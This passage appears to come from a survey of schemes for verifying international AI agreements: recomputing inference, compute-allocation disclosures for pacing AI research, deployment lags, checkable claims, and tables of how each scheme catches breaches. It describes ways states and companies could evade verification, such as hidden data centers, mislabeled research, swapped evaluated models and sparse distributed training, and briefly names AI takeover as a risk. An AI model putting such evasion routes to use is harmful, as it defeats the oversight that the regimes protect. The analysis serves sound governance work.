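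The size does affect how many violations that percentage represents. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 AI chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. At that scale, 0.03 percent is about 5 million requests. Suppose a state makes 1,000 forbidden requests a day and the verifier checks 10,000 at random. The chance of checking at least one forbidden request is:

1,000 × 10,000 / 17 billion ≈ 0.06 percent per day

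Over a year, the chance of detection rises to about 19 percent. Random sampling is therefore good at revealing large covert operations, but it would probably miss a few requests about a biological weapon. The verifier can improve its chances by using the manifest to pick suspicious items.

A low chance of detection may still deter a state. Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Such a state will comply if

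chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

A 19 percent risk might be enough to protect a minor rule, but probably not one whose violation could bring a decisive military advantage.

### Whether this is too much for a first system

Cankaya asks readers whether evidence on every forward pass is "trying too much". One commenter on the online draft thought repeating computations exactly was a much bigger demand than Cankaya had implied. A single component that behaves unpredictably can change the result, and a software update can introduce one without anyone noticing. If operators had to rebuild all their software to avoid this, they would have a strong reason to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

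Cankaya replied that inference results normally repeat exactly. He had repeated the same runs himself, in some cases on different hardware. The results varied only when they depended on which of several simultaneous operations finished first. He also pointed out that the inference code for DeepSeek V4 always gives the same output for the same input.

The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by earlier steps. *If you can't trust then verify* explains that an audit of ordinary training might tie up the whole data center, because the operator would have to rerun everything from the last saved version of the model. Its author speculates that distributed training could help. If separate groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, the verifier might be able to repeat the work of one group.

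Cankaya proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until a way to verify training is ready. He considers training across several data centers unusual because larger clusters will probably make it unnecessary. This is less cautious than the Oxford team's assumption, and a state might choose distributed training because it is hard to monitor. In that case, Cankaya would have the verifier sample the links between sites without warning.

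The commenter also worried about false alarms. If the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and 0.1 percent fail for innocent reasons, there would be about 300 false alarms a month, and a real violation could easily get lost among them. A cheat might not need to avoid detection if the verifier had learned to dismiss alarms. The draft acknowledges this problem and calls for tests to identify common faults, then an agreed procedure for investigating the rest, but it doesn't specify the procedure. Repeating a declared computation exactly can show that it took place, but judgments about whether its purpose was forbidden will sometimes be wrong.

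Another reader suggested starting with a cheaper method that uses data cloud providers already collect. This data could help distinguish training from inference, and an unclear result could lead to an inspection. Verifiers would learn much less about what each job did, but the method could be ready sooner. The choice depends partly on the agreement. A rough classification might be enough for a temporary ban on large training runs, while a ban on particular uses would need evidence closer to what Cankaya proposes.

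Neither approach works on chips the verifier doesn't know about. When a commenter raised this, Cankaya agreed that tracking chips was very important but said it was outside the scope of his draft and more of a political problem than a technical one. Shavit had made chip tracking one of the three parts of his design. In Baker and colleagues' terms, Cankaya addresses the accuracy of declarations (1.A), their compliance with the rules (1.B) and undeclared work on known clusters (2.A), but not hidden clusters (2.B). A state that can build a secret data center could therefore evade even a perfect version of his system.

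## Schemes that divide compute by its use

Some rules can be verified with much less evidence than a record of every forward pass. In the second half of 2026, several researchers proposed checking only what share of a company's compute goes to making AI more capable, or whether one specific statement about a cluster is true. Most were responding to a July 2026 letter. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies used the letter to ask the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and the signatories wanted governments to be able to control how fast this happens.

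Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive. Lifland defines it as delaying the time at which developers reach a given level of capability. IFP prefers a conditional version, in which analysts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safety work. Under either definition, a company that is pacing can keep its chips running, so nobody can tell by counting them whether it is pacing.

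### Limiting research as a whole

The simplest way to pace would be to delay large training runs. Lifland objects that researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, creating a "software overhang" of unused improvements. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold in a year, a company that postponed a training run for that year could get as much out of it as from a run ten times the size today. China or others might also steal the unused improvements.

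Lifland therefore wants to limit the compute for all AI research and development (R&D), including the experiments that lead to better algorithms. This would also keep fixed training thresholds effective for longer, to the extent that algorithmic progress depends on large experiments.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) contains an earlier version of this idea. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. Safety research also improves capabilities somewhat, so the group's modeling assumed that companies would progress as if they used 10 percent of their compute for capabilities research.

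A company could get around the minimum for customers by letting an outside firm generate training data with the company's model and then buying the data back, which would make research look like customer service. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

Capping research at a percentage of compute doesn't limit the absolute amount of research. A company that cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute reduces that research by a factor of 3.3. If its total compute doubles every year, the research returns to its old size after about 21 months, although it is still smaller than it would have been without the cut. Between states, equal percentages would preserve the lead of whichever side has more chips, so the other side might prefer a limit in chip-hours.

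### Whether every proposal needs disclosures

Lifland proposes a "verified compute allocation disclosure" (VCAD) as a first step. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI R&D, safety research and outside customers, and third-party auditors would check the reports. To show how widely this would be useful, he asks four questions about any pacing proposal. The table applies them to two examples.

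| Question | Cap of 10 percent on R&D compute | No large training runs until safeguards are in place |
|---|---|---|
| Does the slowdown depend on a condition? | No | Yes, on the missing safeguards |
| Which safeguards does it require? | None | For example, monitoring of AI systems |
| Which inputs to research does it limit? | Compute for R&D | Large training runs, for as long as safeguards are missing |
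| What must someone verify? | Total compute and how the company divides it | The safeguards, and that no data center is doing such a run |

Lifland argues that nearly every proposal short of switching off the chips depends on VCAD. The argument has three steps:

1. Every proposal needs a way to limit the inputs to research. Even a rule about safeguards has to restrict companies that haven't adopted them.
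2. A company can evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on compute the auditors can't see, or by misreporting the work they can see.
3. Auditors therefore have to confirm how the company uses its visible compute and rule out hidden compute, and VCAD consists of these two checks.

The first step is true of most rules about how companies develop AI. A government could enforce a safeguard with fines instead, but it would still need to know whether the company had applied the safeguard everywhere. This leads to the second step, which is hard to dispute. Checking that a company has declared all its chips is the same problem the IAEA faced with uranium declarations in Iraq.

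The third step is weaker, because accounting for all compute doesn't require sorting it into research, safety and customers. To verify a ban on large training runs, auditors only need to establish that no job anywhere is such a run. Other rules require more detail than a list of percentages provides. If companies could use only models at least nine months old for their research, auditors would need to know which model each job runs and check that nobody is using a newer public model, perhaps a competitor's, for research. All these rules require something like a complete log of workloads, from which an auditor can also calculate the percentages. Lifland himself says that the public disclosure is the less necessary part.

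People other than auditors can also expose a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. An employee can reveal a secret project even if the company keeps no log. The AI Futures Project thought in August that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify compute shares within one country if the government imposed harsh penalties. So VCAD is probably necessary to show that a company has broken no rule, though some violators could be caught without it.

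Lifland gives his confidence in the argument as "medium" and calls VCAD "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" for some rules. Dean and Larsen, who worked out the proposal in detail a week later, make the more modest claim that something like VCAD is clearly needed for limits on compute and would strongly benefit most other approaches.

### From a log to a percentage

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every workload, recording the chip type, the chip-hours and the time. The rest of the entry would depend on the kind of work.

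| Workload | Further information in the log |
|---|---|
| R&D | Who owns the job, its code and datasets, which agent started it, and which jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | Account key, model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the company trains on the result |
| Inference inside the company | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, transcript, and the workload it monitors |

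The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start experiments themselves. Without the links, an auditor might see an employee's harmless conversation with a coding agent and miss the large experiment that the agent launched. The log would omit transcripts for customers whose contracts bar the company from keeping any of their data, so an auditor would have to judge those customers' work from the account, the model and the number of tokens.

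The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The reported share for each use depends on the conversion ratios. Suppose a company uses 500,000 H100s to serve customers and 200,000 newer chips for research, and each newer chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. Research then takes half of the compute. If the company counts each newer chip as only 2 H100s, the reported research share drops to 44 percent, even though the chips are used in the same way. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios.

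Next, people and AI systems classify each job by whether it contributes to capabilities. The company also estimates how much compute is idle because of spare chips, downtime and racks it hasn't started using. Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, one for a company at full speed and one for a company that is pacing.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
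| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The row for customer use that feeds back into training takes a different approach to the loophole in the August proposal. A company may train on its customers' conversations, but if it does, the compute that produced them counts toward capabilities.

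Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so a company that paces can still earn money from it. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement.

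### How large the error could be

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that verifiers could check then or in the near future. Whether they can depends on how hard companies try to cheat. A company gains little by falsifying a disclosure that is only for information, but once a cap limits its research, it gains from every hour of compute it can move to another category. Dean and Larsen conclude that their baseline method, in which a company logs and classifies its work and an outside auditor checks the result, is not robust enough to verify a slowdown.

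They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure. Like most numbers in their proposal, this is an estimate rather than the result of a trial. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, one that reports 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent, 40 percent more than the cap allows. Auditors could still easily tell it apart from one using 66 percent.

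The same error matters more if the aim is to rule out one dangerous project. For a company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, or about 130 million chip-hours over three months. The regime that Baker and colleagues designed is meant to detect work on only thousands of chips. A verified disclosure can therefore give good evidence that a company has slowed its research overall, but very little evidence that it hasn't trained a particular forbidden model.

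*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) includes a possible remedy that combines a cap on total R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on the compute for any single training run. Without the per-run limit, a company could obey a 20 percent cap and still put nearly all of its allowance into one huge run. The tax, though, would make accurate logs more important, because a company well below the cap would save money on every hour of research it mislabeled, whereas it would have no reason to mislabel if there were only a cap.

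Two of the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen are using compute outside the company and misclassifying capabilities research. Both can happen without anyone explicitly lying, as staff gradually learn which description of a project causes the least trouble. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each disclosure that they aren't doing these things, and publish it in a form where false statements carry penalties. These disclosures could start in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53 and later move to financial reports. The chief executive and the board would then have a personal reason to check the numbers.

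This incentive works inside a country whose courts can punish the company. A government that was itself hiding the research would be unlikely to prosecute anyone for a false report. The AI Futures Project expects that an international version would need stronger hardware-based checks, such as network taps, and measures against "dark compute" outside the agreement. The two governments would also have to agree on auditors, which would be harder than the United States appointing its own.

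### What counts as capabilities research

Even an honest company with perfect logs would have trouble filling in the table, because much research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, a team might build a test of whether AI agents follow instructions during long tasks. The test helps find dangerous behavior, but if the company later trains its next model on the same tasks, the work also makes that model more useful. The company may not have decided whether to do this when the auditor looks at the job.

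Some capabilities research is easy to recognize, such as training a stronger model, filtering data for it or running experiments to improve algorithms. For the rest, the company knows much more than the auditor about how useful a result is. The AI Futures Project thinks that most research will probably mix capabilities work with other work, and that a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two.

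Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also serves another purpose. They admit that they can't give a crisp definition, but they don't think an exact one is necessary as long as companies can't use the other categories to make large gains in capability. The rule makes evasion harder, but it also puts useful safety research under the cap, where it has to compete for compute with the company's most profitable projects. A safety team might then avoid studying the newest models, since that work is especially likely to improve them.

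The August proposal requires publication instead of classifying research. A company that did capabilities research in its safety allocation would pay for all the compute and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. But researchers who must publish their code may avoid using the company's production systems, which would make their results less relevant to those systems. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. It would start with a minimum allocation of about 5 percent, so that little is lost if all of it goes to capabilities.

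Publication is also a weaker deterrent between states. If China and the United States both benefit from published improvements, neither gains on the other, but both advance toward the capability they meant to delay.

Dean and Larsen use publication on a smaller scale. A disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, would describe something like 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, which the company would select at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project would appear in the sample is

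1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

Readers would still have to recognize the project from its description, so the sample is more useful for finding mislabeled work that looks like capabilities research than for settling the ambiguous cases.

The boundary between safety research and customer service might also matter. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits both the loss of services to customers and the delay of any new capability. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

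These results depend heavily on what Gan assumes about the danger and the value of safety research, and the limit on delay reduces how much cuts to capabilities research can help. Still, if the model is roughly right, an auditor who checked only the capabilities share would miss the most important change. Gan also finds little disadvantage in committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well the safety research will work. This doesn't hold if that research also advances capabilities, so the classification problem matters here too.

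### Limits on something other than shares

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally. One way to do this is a deployment lag, which lets a company use a model for AI R&D only once it reaches a certain age. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean conclude that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that the difference is small enough to choose between them on political feasibility. Setting feasibility aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and more of a lag's benefits come in the long run.

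Under a lag, a verifier checks which model research uses instead of how much compute it uses. This is easier to check for a single job, because an auditor can compare the model with an approved list. But the auditor still has to decide whether the job counts as AI R&D, because applying the lag to every job would also stop companies from using their new models for anything else. An exception for safety research would again require someone to separate it from capabilities research.

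AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors audit only the jobs that use the most compute, to check whether they are capabilities research. This takes far fewer judgments than classifying every job. It would suit a rule against large automated research projects, but a company could still make considerable progress through thousands of experiments too small to be audited.

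### One claim at a time

A company may also want to prove a single claim without accounting for everything it does. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of such claims.

| Claim | What could still be wrong if it is true |
|---|---|
| This compute is only doing inference | The inference may produce data for training elsewhere, or run agents that do AI research |
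| The model running here is a specific one that passed certain tests | The tests may miss a danger, or people may use the model for a forbidden purpose |
| Training here follows agreed code and data | The agreed code and data may produce a dangerous model |

Training and capabilities research are different things, so the claim about inference does not establish that nobody is improving AI on these chips, even though it sounds closest to doing so. Much modern training relies on inference, because a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the developer trains it on the better attempts. Dean and Larsen classify those attempts as internal inference and count them toward capabilities. An operator could therefore truthfully claim that a data center does only inference while using it entirely for capabilities research. A ban on training would also stop a safety team that needed to train a small model.

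A deployment lag depends on the claim about the model, and Amodo mentions internal AI R&D as a case where that claim would apply. For the lag to work, the claim has to hold for every cluster the company could use for research. Amodo's claims cover particular compute, so by themselves they don't establish what share of a company's total compute goes to a given use. If a company declares 1 million chips and uses 200,000 of them for capabilities research, its declared share is 20 percent. If it also has 100,000 hidden chips used only for capabilities research, the true share is about 27 percent, even though every statement about the declared chips is correct.

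An advantage of claims about particular compute is that a company can prove one for a single data center while its other sites remain unmonitored. Two rivals could therefore try out the equipment before relying on it for anything important. They can also limit the information they exchange. Amodo wants the parties to define a small set of checkable claims while the company withholds its weights, customers' data and test questions.

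Amodo doesn't consider its list definitive. It asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools work for several claims and others for only one. Engineers who guess wrong could spend years on a device that no agreement needs. IFP proposes a consortium of industry, philanthropy and government to define which properties of AI workloads its members want to verify, and by when. IFP describes the field as immature and says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on it worldwide.

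Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other authors whose paper the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, 2026, start one step earlier, with the goals that governments want to reach. They examine how such a goal can become a concrete claim that someone can check. For pacing, the steps might look like this:

1. Goal: AI systems should not improve their successors faster than people can make them safe.
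2. Rule: each company may use at most 20 percent of its compute for capabilities research.
3. Claim: from March 1 to March 14, this cluster only served outside customers, using a model on the approved list.

The claim is much easier to check than the goal, but it covers only one cluster for two weeks, and the rule works only if 20 percent is slow enough. Negotiators would need many such claims to show that the rule is being followed, including one about hidden clusters, and a different kind of evidence to tell whether the rule achieves the goal.

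The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verifying claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the first relies mainly on people with access, the second on technical evidence about a computation, and the third on the equipment around it. To check the claim about the cluster, an auditor could review the logs and interview staff, the operator could supply a signed hash of the model, and a network tap could record what left the building. A hash might identify the model correctly without showing who used it, so the auditor would still have to examine the customers' accounts.

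These three categories group methods, while Amodo's list groups claims and Dean and Larsen's table groups uses of compute. A negotiator could use all three schemes for the same agreement. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Neither Lifland's auditors nor California's courts could provide such tools.

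## The schemes side by side

The table below compares nine of these schemes, so that negotiators choosing or combining them can see what each leaves out. "Target" marks a layer that the scheme checks for its own sake. "Indirect" marks a layer that only supplies evidence about something else, or that comes up outside the main scheme.

The "data centers" column covers only which sites exist and what hardware they hold. The "weights" column covers only where the copies of a finished model are; which model is served to users belongs under "deployment."

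| Scheme | Chip supply | Data centers | Data and code | Training runs | Weights | Evaluations | Deployment | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Indirect | Target | Indirect | Target | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Indirect |
| Scher and Thiergart | Target | Indirect | Indirect | Target | Indirect | Target | Indirect | Indirect |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Indirect | Target | Target | Indirect | Absent | Target | Target | Indirect |
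| Baker and colleagues | Indirect | Target | Target | Target | Indirect | Target | Target | Indirect |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Indirect | Indirect | Target | Target | Indirect | Target | Target | Target |
| Krawec | Indirect | Target | Absent | Indirect | Absent | Indirect | Indirect | Absent |
| Cankaya | Absent | Absent | Indirect | Target | Indirect | Indirect | Target | Absent |
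| Amodo | Absent | Absent | Target | Target | Absent | Indirect | Target | Indirect |
| Lifland; Dean and Larsen | Absent | Target | Indirect | Indirect | Absent | Absent | Target | Indirect |

The row for Krawec covers only her three worked examples. The table omits Shavit's design because later schemes check training runs in a similar way. It also omits the paper by Shih and colleagues, which sorts methods rather than targets.

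### Marks a reader might dispute

Scher and Thiergart are rated "indirect" because they prefer to find computing power by following chips from the factory, since they doubt that anyone could reliably detect a secret site. The rating may look too low, because they would still monitor both chips and data centers and would send inspectors into the data centers.

Wasil and colleagues include chip factory inspections among their ten methods, but neither of the two violations they consider takes place in a factory. The mark for evaluations is less clear-cut. They leave methods for checking required evaluations to future work, but the inspectors they would send to AI developers would look at whether staff carry out evaluations and safeguards properly.

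The "target" mark for Baker and colleagues under data and code has a limit. A rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data is within their scope, but a rule about all of it may not be, because a developer could break it with very little computing. Developers would also have to declare their weights, but this doesn't justify a higher mark in that column, because the declaration is meant to let the verifier test the model, and only a footnote discusses where other copies are.

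*Verification for International AI Governance* focuses mainly on what data centers compute. It relies on satellites and intelligence gathering to find out what another state is building, but these reveal only the broad outline.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists a few things that verifiers could check now or soon: the amount, allocation and location of compute, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety evaluations. The list includes training runs only as one possible way to allocate compute.

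Dean and Larsen group training with other research and give serving customers its own category. Their log counts evaluations as a use of compute, so an auditor could see how many chip-hours a test took but not whether the model passed. Amodo comes closer to covering test results because it includes the claim that the model in use passed certain evaluations. Proving that claim establishes which model is running, but someone must already have run the tests.

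### One agreement and six breaches

Suppose that two states accept two rules:

- No training run may use more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Nobody may deploy a model at large scale before it passes agreed evaluations.

Most of the schemes assume some kind of reporting, so suppose also that both states must declare their large clusters and what they use them for. The six breaches are:

- **Hidden data center.** One state secretly builds a site with 50,000 H100s. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a single run there would pass the limit in 58 days.
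- **Undeclared run.** A company trains a model above the limit in a data center that inspectors know about, and leaves the run out of its declaration.
- **False account.** A company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run and declares 8 × 10²⁵.
- **Failed evaluation.** A company truthfully declares a model that fails its evaluation, then deploys it to millions of people anyway.
- **Better algorithm.** A small team finds a way to get the results of a forbidden run with a tenth of the compute.
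- **Copied model.** Someone copies the weights of the model that failed and runs it on 16 chips.

The next table shows where each breach belongs in each scheme.

| Scheme | Hidden data center | Undeclared run | False account | Failed evaluation | Better algorithm | Copied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Unauthorized data center | Unauthorized training run | Unauthorized training run | None; future work | Only if the agreement restricts algorithms | None; future work |
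| Scher and Thiergart | Locating chips | No large training run | No large training run | Authentic evaluations | None | Security for weights, outside the three goals |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Location of compute | Allocation of compute | Allocation of compute | Compliance with safety evaluations | None | None |
| Baker and colleagues | 2.B | 2.A | 1.A | 1.B | None | Outside the scope, but two evidence layers might help |
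| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Satellites and intelligence | Rules on computations | Rules on computations | Rules on deployment | Only if a rule covers algorithms | Model registry and similar tools |
| Krawec | Public database | None | Voluntary reports | Voluntary reports | Public database, if the team publishes | None |
| Cankaya | None | Traffic that no declared job explains | Recomputation that gives a different result | Model not on the approved list | None | Only on monitored chips |
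| Amodo | None | Claim that the chips do only inference | Claim about code and data | Claim about the model in use | Only in monitored training | Only on monitored chips |
| Lifland; Dean and Larsen | Hidden compute | Hidden compute | Claimed allocation | None; a separate check | Capabilities research | Hidden compute, but too little to notice |

The test favors Baker and colleagues, because the first four breaches are the four ways of cheating that their subgoals cover. The better algorithm and the copied model, by contrast, defeat the purpose of the agreement while complying with its terms, because the new run stays under the limit and 16 chips are not a large-scale deployment.

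Whether an agreement covers the hidden data center also depends on the wording. Without the duty to declare clusters, the data center would be legal until a run there passed the limit. Wasil and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some data centers as violations whatever their chips are doing. Baker and colleagues would include a site of 50,000 chips under their usual definition of large scale. They add that verification may be practical only for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, which would exclude this site.

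An operator who hides a site won't file a hardware inventory for it, so Krawec's inventory can't reveal this breach by itself. Her public database might, for example if shipping records pointed to chips that no declared site had received. The inventory can't reveal the undeclared run either, because every chip is where it should be.

The evaluation rule gives the parties another chance to catch the better algorithm. If the team's company deploys the new model widely, the model has to pass the same tests as any other, even though its training was legal. Nothing in the agreement applies if the company uses the model only internally and at a small scale.

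Only Dean and Larsen would routinely record the team's work, since they count experiments to improve algorithms as capabilities research. But the published figure would hardly change. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for the same kind of limit and treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow a whole company down, but it would by design exclude a discovery that needed little computing.

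Checking Amodo's claim about training would reveal the new algorithm if the team used it in a monitored run, because the code would no longer match what the parties had agreed. The team could avoid this by training on other chips.

Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips, and perhaps network taps, might show that a model has not been copied elsewhere. Chips could encrypt the weights so that only other chips with the same features could read them. The other evidence layers would be less effective, because running a model on 16 chips takes few people and the computing would fall within the sensors' margin of error. Wasil and colleagues suggest future work on hardware licenses that detect unauthorized code for running models.

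### Different words for the same check

Each column of the second table groups roughly equivalent terms. "Locating chips," "location of compute," "2.B" and "hidden compute" all refer to the search for undeclared computing power. "Compute accounting," used by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, overlaps heavily with Lifland's "verified allocation." Under either approach, the verifier must explain where the chip-hours went, but Lifland's version also sorts them by purpose.

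Some schemes group the same targets differently. Wasil and colleagues put undeclared runs and false reports under one heading because they are interested in whether a forbidden run took place. Baker and colleagues separate the two because the first requires a search for missing chip-hours and the second requires a test of whether a report is true. Scher and Thiergart also use one heading, but their methods for it include both the search and the test.

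Lifland divides computing by whether the auditors can see it, so a job that bypasses the log is hidden even if it runs in a building they visit every week. His check for hidden compute covers both 2.A and 2.B in the scheme by Baker and colleagues, and his check on the claimed allocation resembles 1.A. Converting his scheme into theirs would require splitting the check for hidden compute in two and adding 1.B.

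Other translations work in only one direction. Dean and Larsen's log records the chip-hours of each job and links related jobs, so an auditor could use it to calculate the size of a training run. Nobody could do this from the published percentages. In their example of a company that is pacing, 20 percent of compute goes to capabilities. If the company has the equivalent of 1 million H100s, this is the amount of computing it does in two weeks:

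200,000 chips × 336 hours × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly enough for a run at the limit, and three weeks would be more than enough. The company would report the same 20 percent if it had used the time for thousands of small experiments. A state would therefore need access to the log to enforce the training limit.

The word "evaluation" obscures a larger difference. A company might have two models, one that passes the agreed tests and one that fails, and submit the first while secretly serving the second to its customers. The score would be authentic and high enough, so a verifier who checked only those two things would find no violation. Checking Amodo's claim about which model is running would expose the switch. Scher and Thiergart would find it by comparing the tested model with the deployed one, and Baker and colleagues would treat it as a false declaration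 under 1.A. In the failed evaluation above, by contrast, the company hides nothing, and someone only has to read the result and act on it.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification is meant to establish that monitored chips only run permitted models. It is close to a combination of Amodo's claims about inference and about the model in use. Training verification checks that training follows agreed restrictions, such as a limit on FLOP, and corresponds to parts of 1.A and 1.B in the scheme by Baker and colleagues.

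The test agreement allows training below 10²⁶ FLOP, so inference-only verification on every cluster would forbid much more than the two states agreed to ban. It would suit a global pause on training better. The states could still use it on clusters that only serve customers, so a verifier would have to measure training on fewer clusters.

### Where coverage really differs

Translating between the schemes can't supply a check that is missing from them. Cankaya's scheme and Amodo's claims apply only to chips that the verifier already knows about, so even together they don't cover the hidden data center. Combining either with Scher and Thiergart's methods for locating chips would cover the first four breaches, as would combining Amodo's claims with the two violations listed by Wasil and colleagues.

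Tracking chips and looking for buildings are both meant to find hidden computing power, but they fail in different cases, a difference the table understates. Suppose the state with 50,000 hidden H100s spreads them over 50 sites. Each site would draw about 1 megawatt and might not stand out in satellite images, but a good registry would still show 50,000 chips missing. If the chips were instead old ones that never entered the registry, all in one large building, the registry would show nothing wrong, but satellite images might reveal the cooling equipment.

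The schemes differ more on evaluations and deployment. Wasil and colleagues concentrate on development and list no violation that covers the company that deploys a model after it fails its evaluation. Lifland considers checks on safeguards useful for some proposals and capability measurements highly desirable for all, but his disclosures include neither. A government that relied on either scheme could enforce the training limit and still miss an open violation of the evaluation rule.

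The weights column is the only one in the first table with no "target" entry. Several schemes include ways to protect or identify weights, usually to make another check easier, such as monitoring every running copy of a model.

### People as witnesses

Six of the nine schemes use people only as a source of evidence about computers. An employee might report a hidden site, for example. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to help verify many kinds of claims, including claims about models and chip production. Dean and Larsen's log lists the owner of a research job, so an auditor knows whom to ask about it.

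*Verification for International AI Governance* is the exception, because it discusses verifying controls on personnel, and claims about access to personnel, separately from using human inspectors. Someone can break a control on personnel, so the verifier has to check what the personnel are doing. Barnett's proposal to track leading researchers would also require this.

The distinction matters most for the better algorithm. A technician who learned of the hidden data center would know it violated the duty to declare clusters and could report it to the verifier. A member of the small team would have nothing to report, because neither rule limits what researchers may discover.

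## Disagreements over access and over what to check first

What a verifier can check also depends on when the agreement starts. Inspectors could visit data centers within months of a treaty, but most devices for checking computations are still prototypes or designs. Researchers disagree about how much of this checking people with access could do until the devices are ready. They also disagree about whether engineers should first focus on showing that chips run only approved models, or develop checks for training at the same time.

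### Inspectors and witnesses

Scher and Thiergart hold that a verifier with more access can often do without advanced technology. Baker and colleagues are less confident. They find that methods relying on personnel are closest to ready, but that it is unclear how well these methods work. They also find that, without further research, a determined state could circumvent chip features and sensors. Harack and colleagues think states could check some agreements with existing hardware.

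These positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because the first two teams have different people in mind. Scher and Thiergart mostly rely on inspectors, who count chips, trace cables and perhaps read code. Baker and colleagues mostly rely on employees, who report or reveal what they know. An inspector can trace a cable even if nobody is willing to talk, so doubts about whistleblowers in an authoritarian state don't apply to inspections. But inspectors can only examine sites they know about, and an employee might be the first to mention an undeclared one.

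The two teams also assume different levels of access. Scher and Thiergart describe what a verifier could do if the host allowed it, including reading the code on the chips. Baker and colleagues look for methods that work while the prover keeps most of its secrets. Inspectors with full access to the code could probably tell whether a cluster was training a model, but a government might refuse that access because of everything else they would see.

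A government that refuses access could accept a cruder rule instead. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check. Checking that a building draws no power doesn't require reading code. But at Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per chip, shutting down 1 million H100s would idle $30 billion of hardware, and customers would lose the services those chips were running. On this view, states need verification devices mainly so that they can switch the data centers back on.

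### Where the positions conflict

The teams disagree about whether inspectors could verify a ban on large training runs with little new technology. Scher and Thiergart think they might be able to, by checking that only slow connections join the groups of chips in a data center. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute. The teams differ partly because Harack and colleagues want to cover detailed rules on secret military work, which inspectors couldn't check by looking at the cables. They also make different assumptions about how much data a training run has to send over the slow connections.

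In the earlier example, a pod of 128 chips is allowed to send out 1 megabyte per second. If the gradients fill 1 terabyte, the pod could send them only about 8 times in 90 days. A better method that sends a thousandth as much data each time would cut an exchange to 17 minutes and leave room for about 7,800 in 90 days. That could well be enough for a useful run, especially if each pod trains on its own for a while between exchanges. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across separate sites will work well, and Scher and Thiergart admit that better methods might defeat their limit. Experiments on distributed training could settle whether such methods work well enough to do so, and therefore whether inspectors with a wiring plan can enforce the ban.

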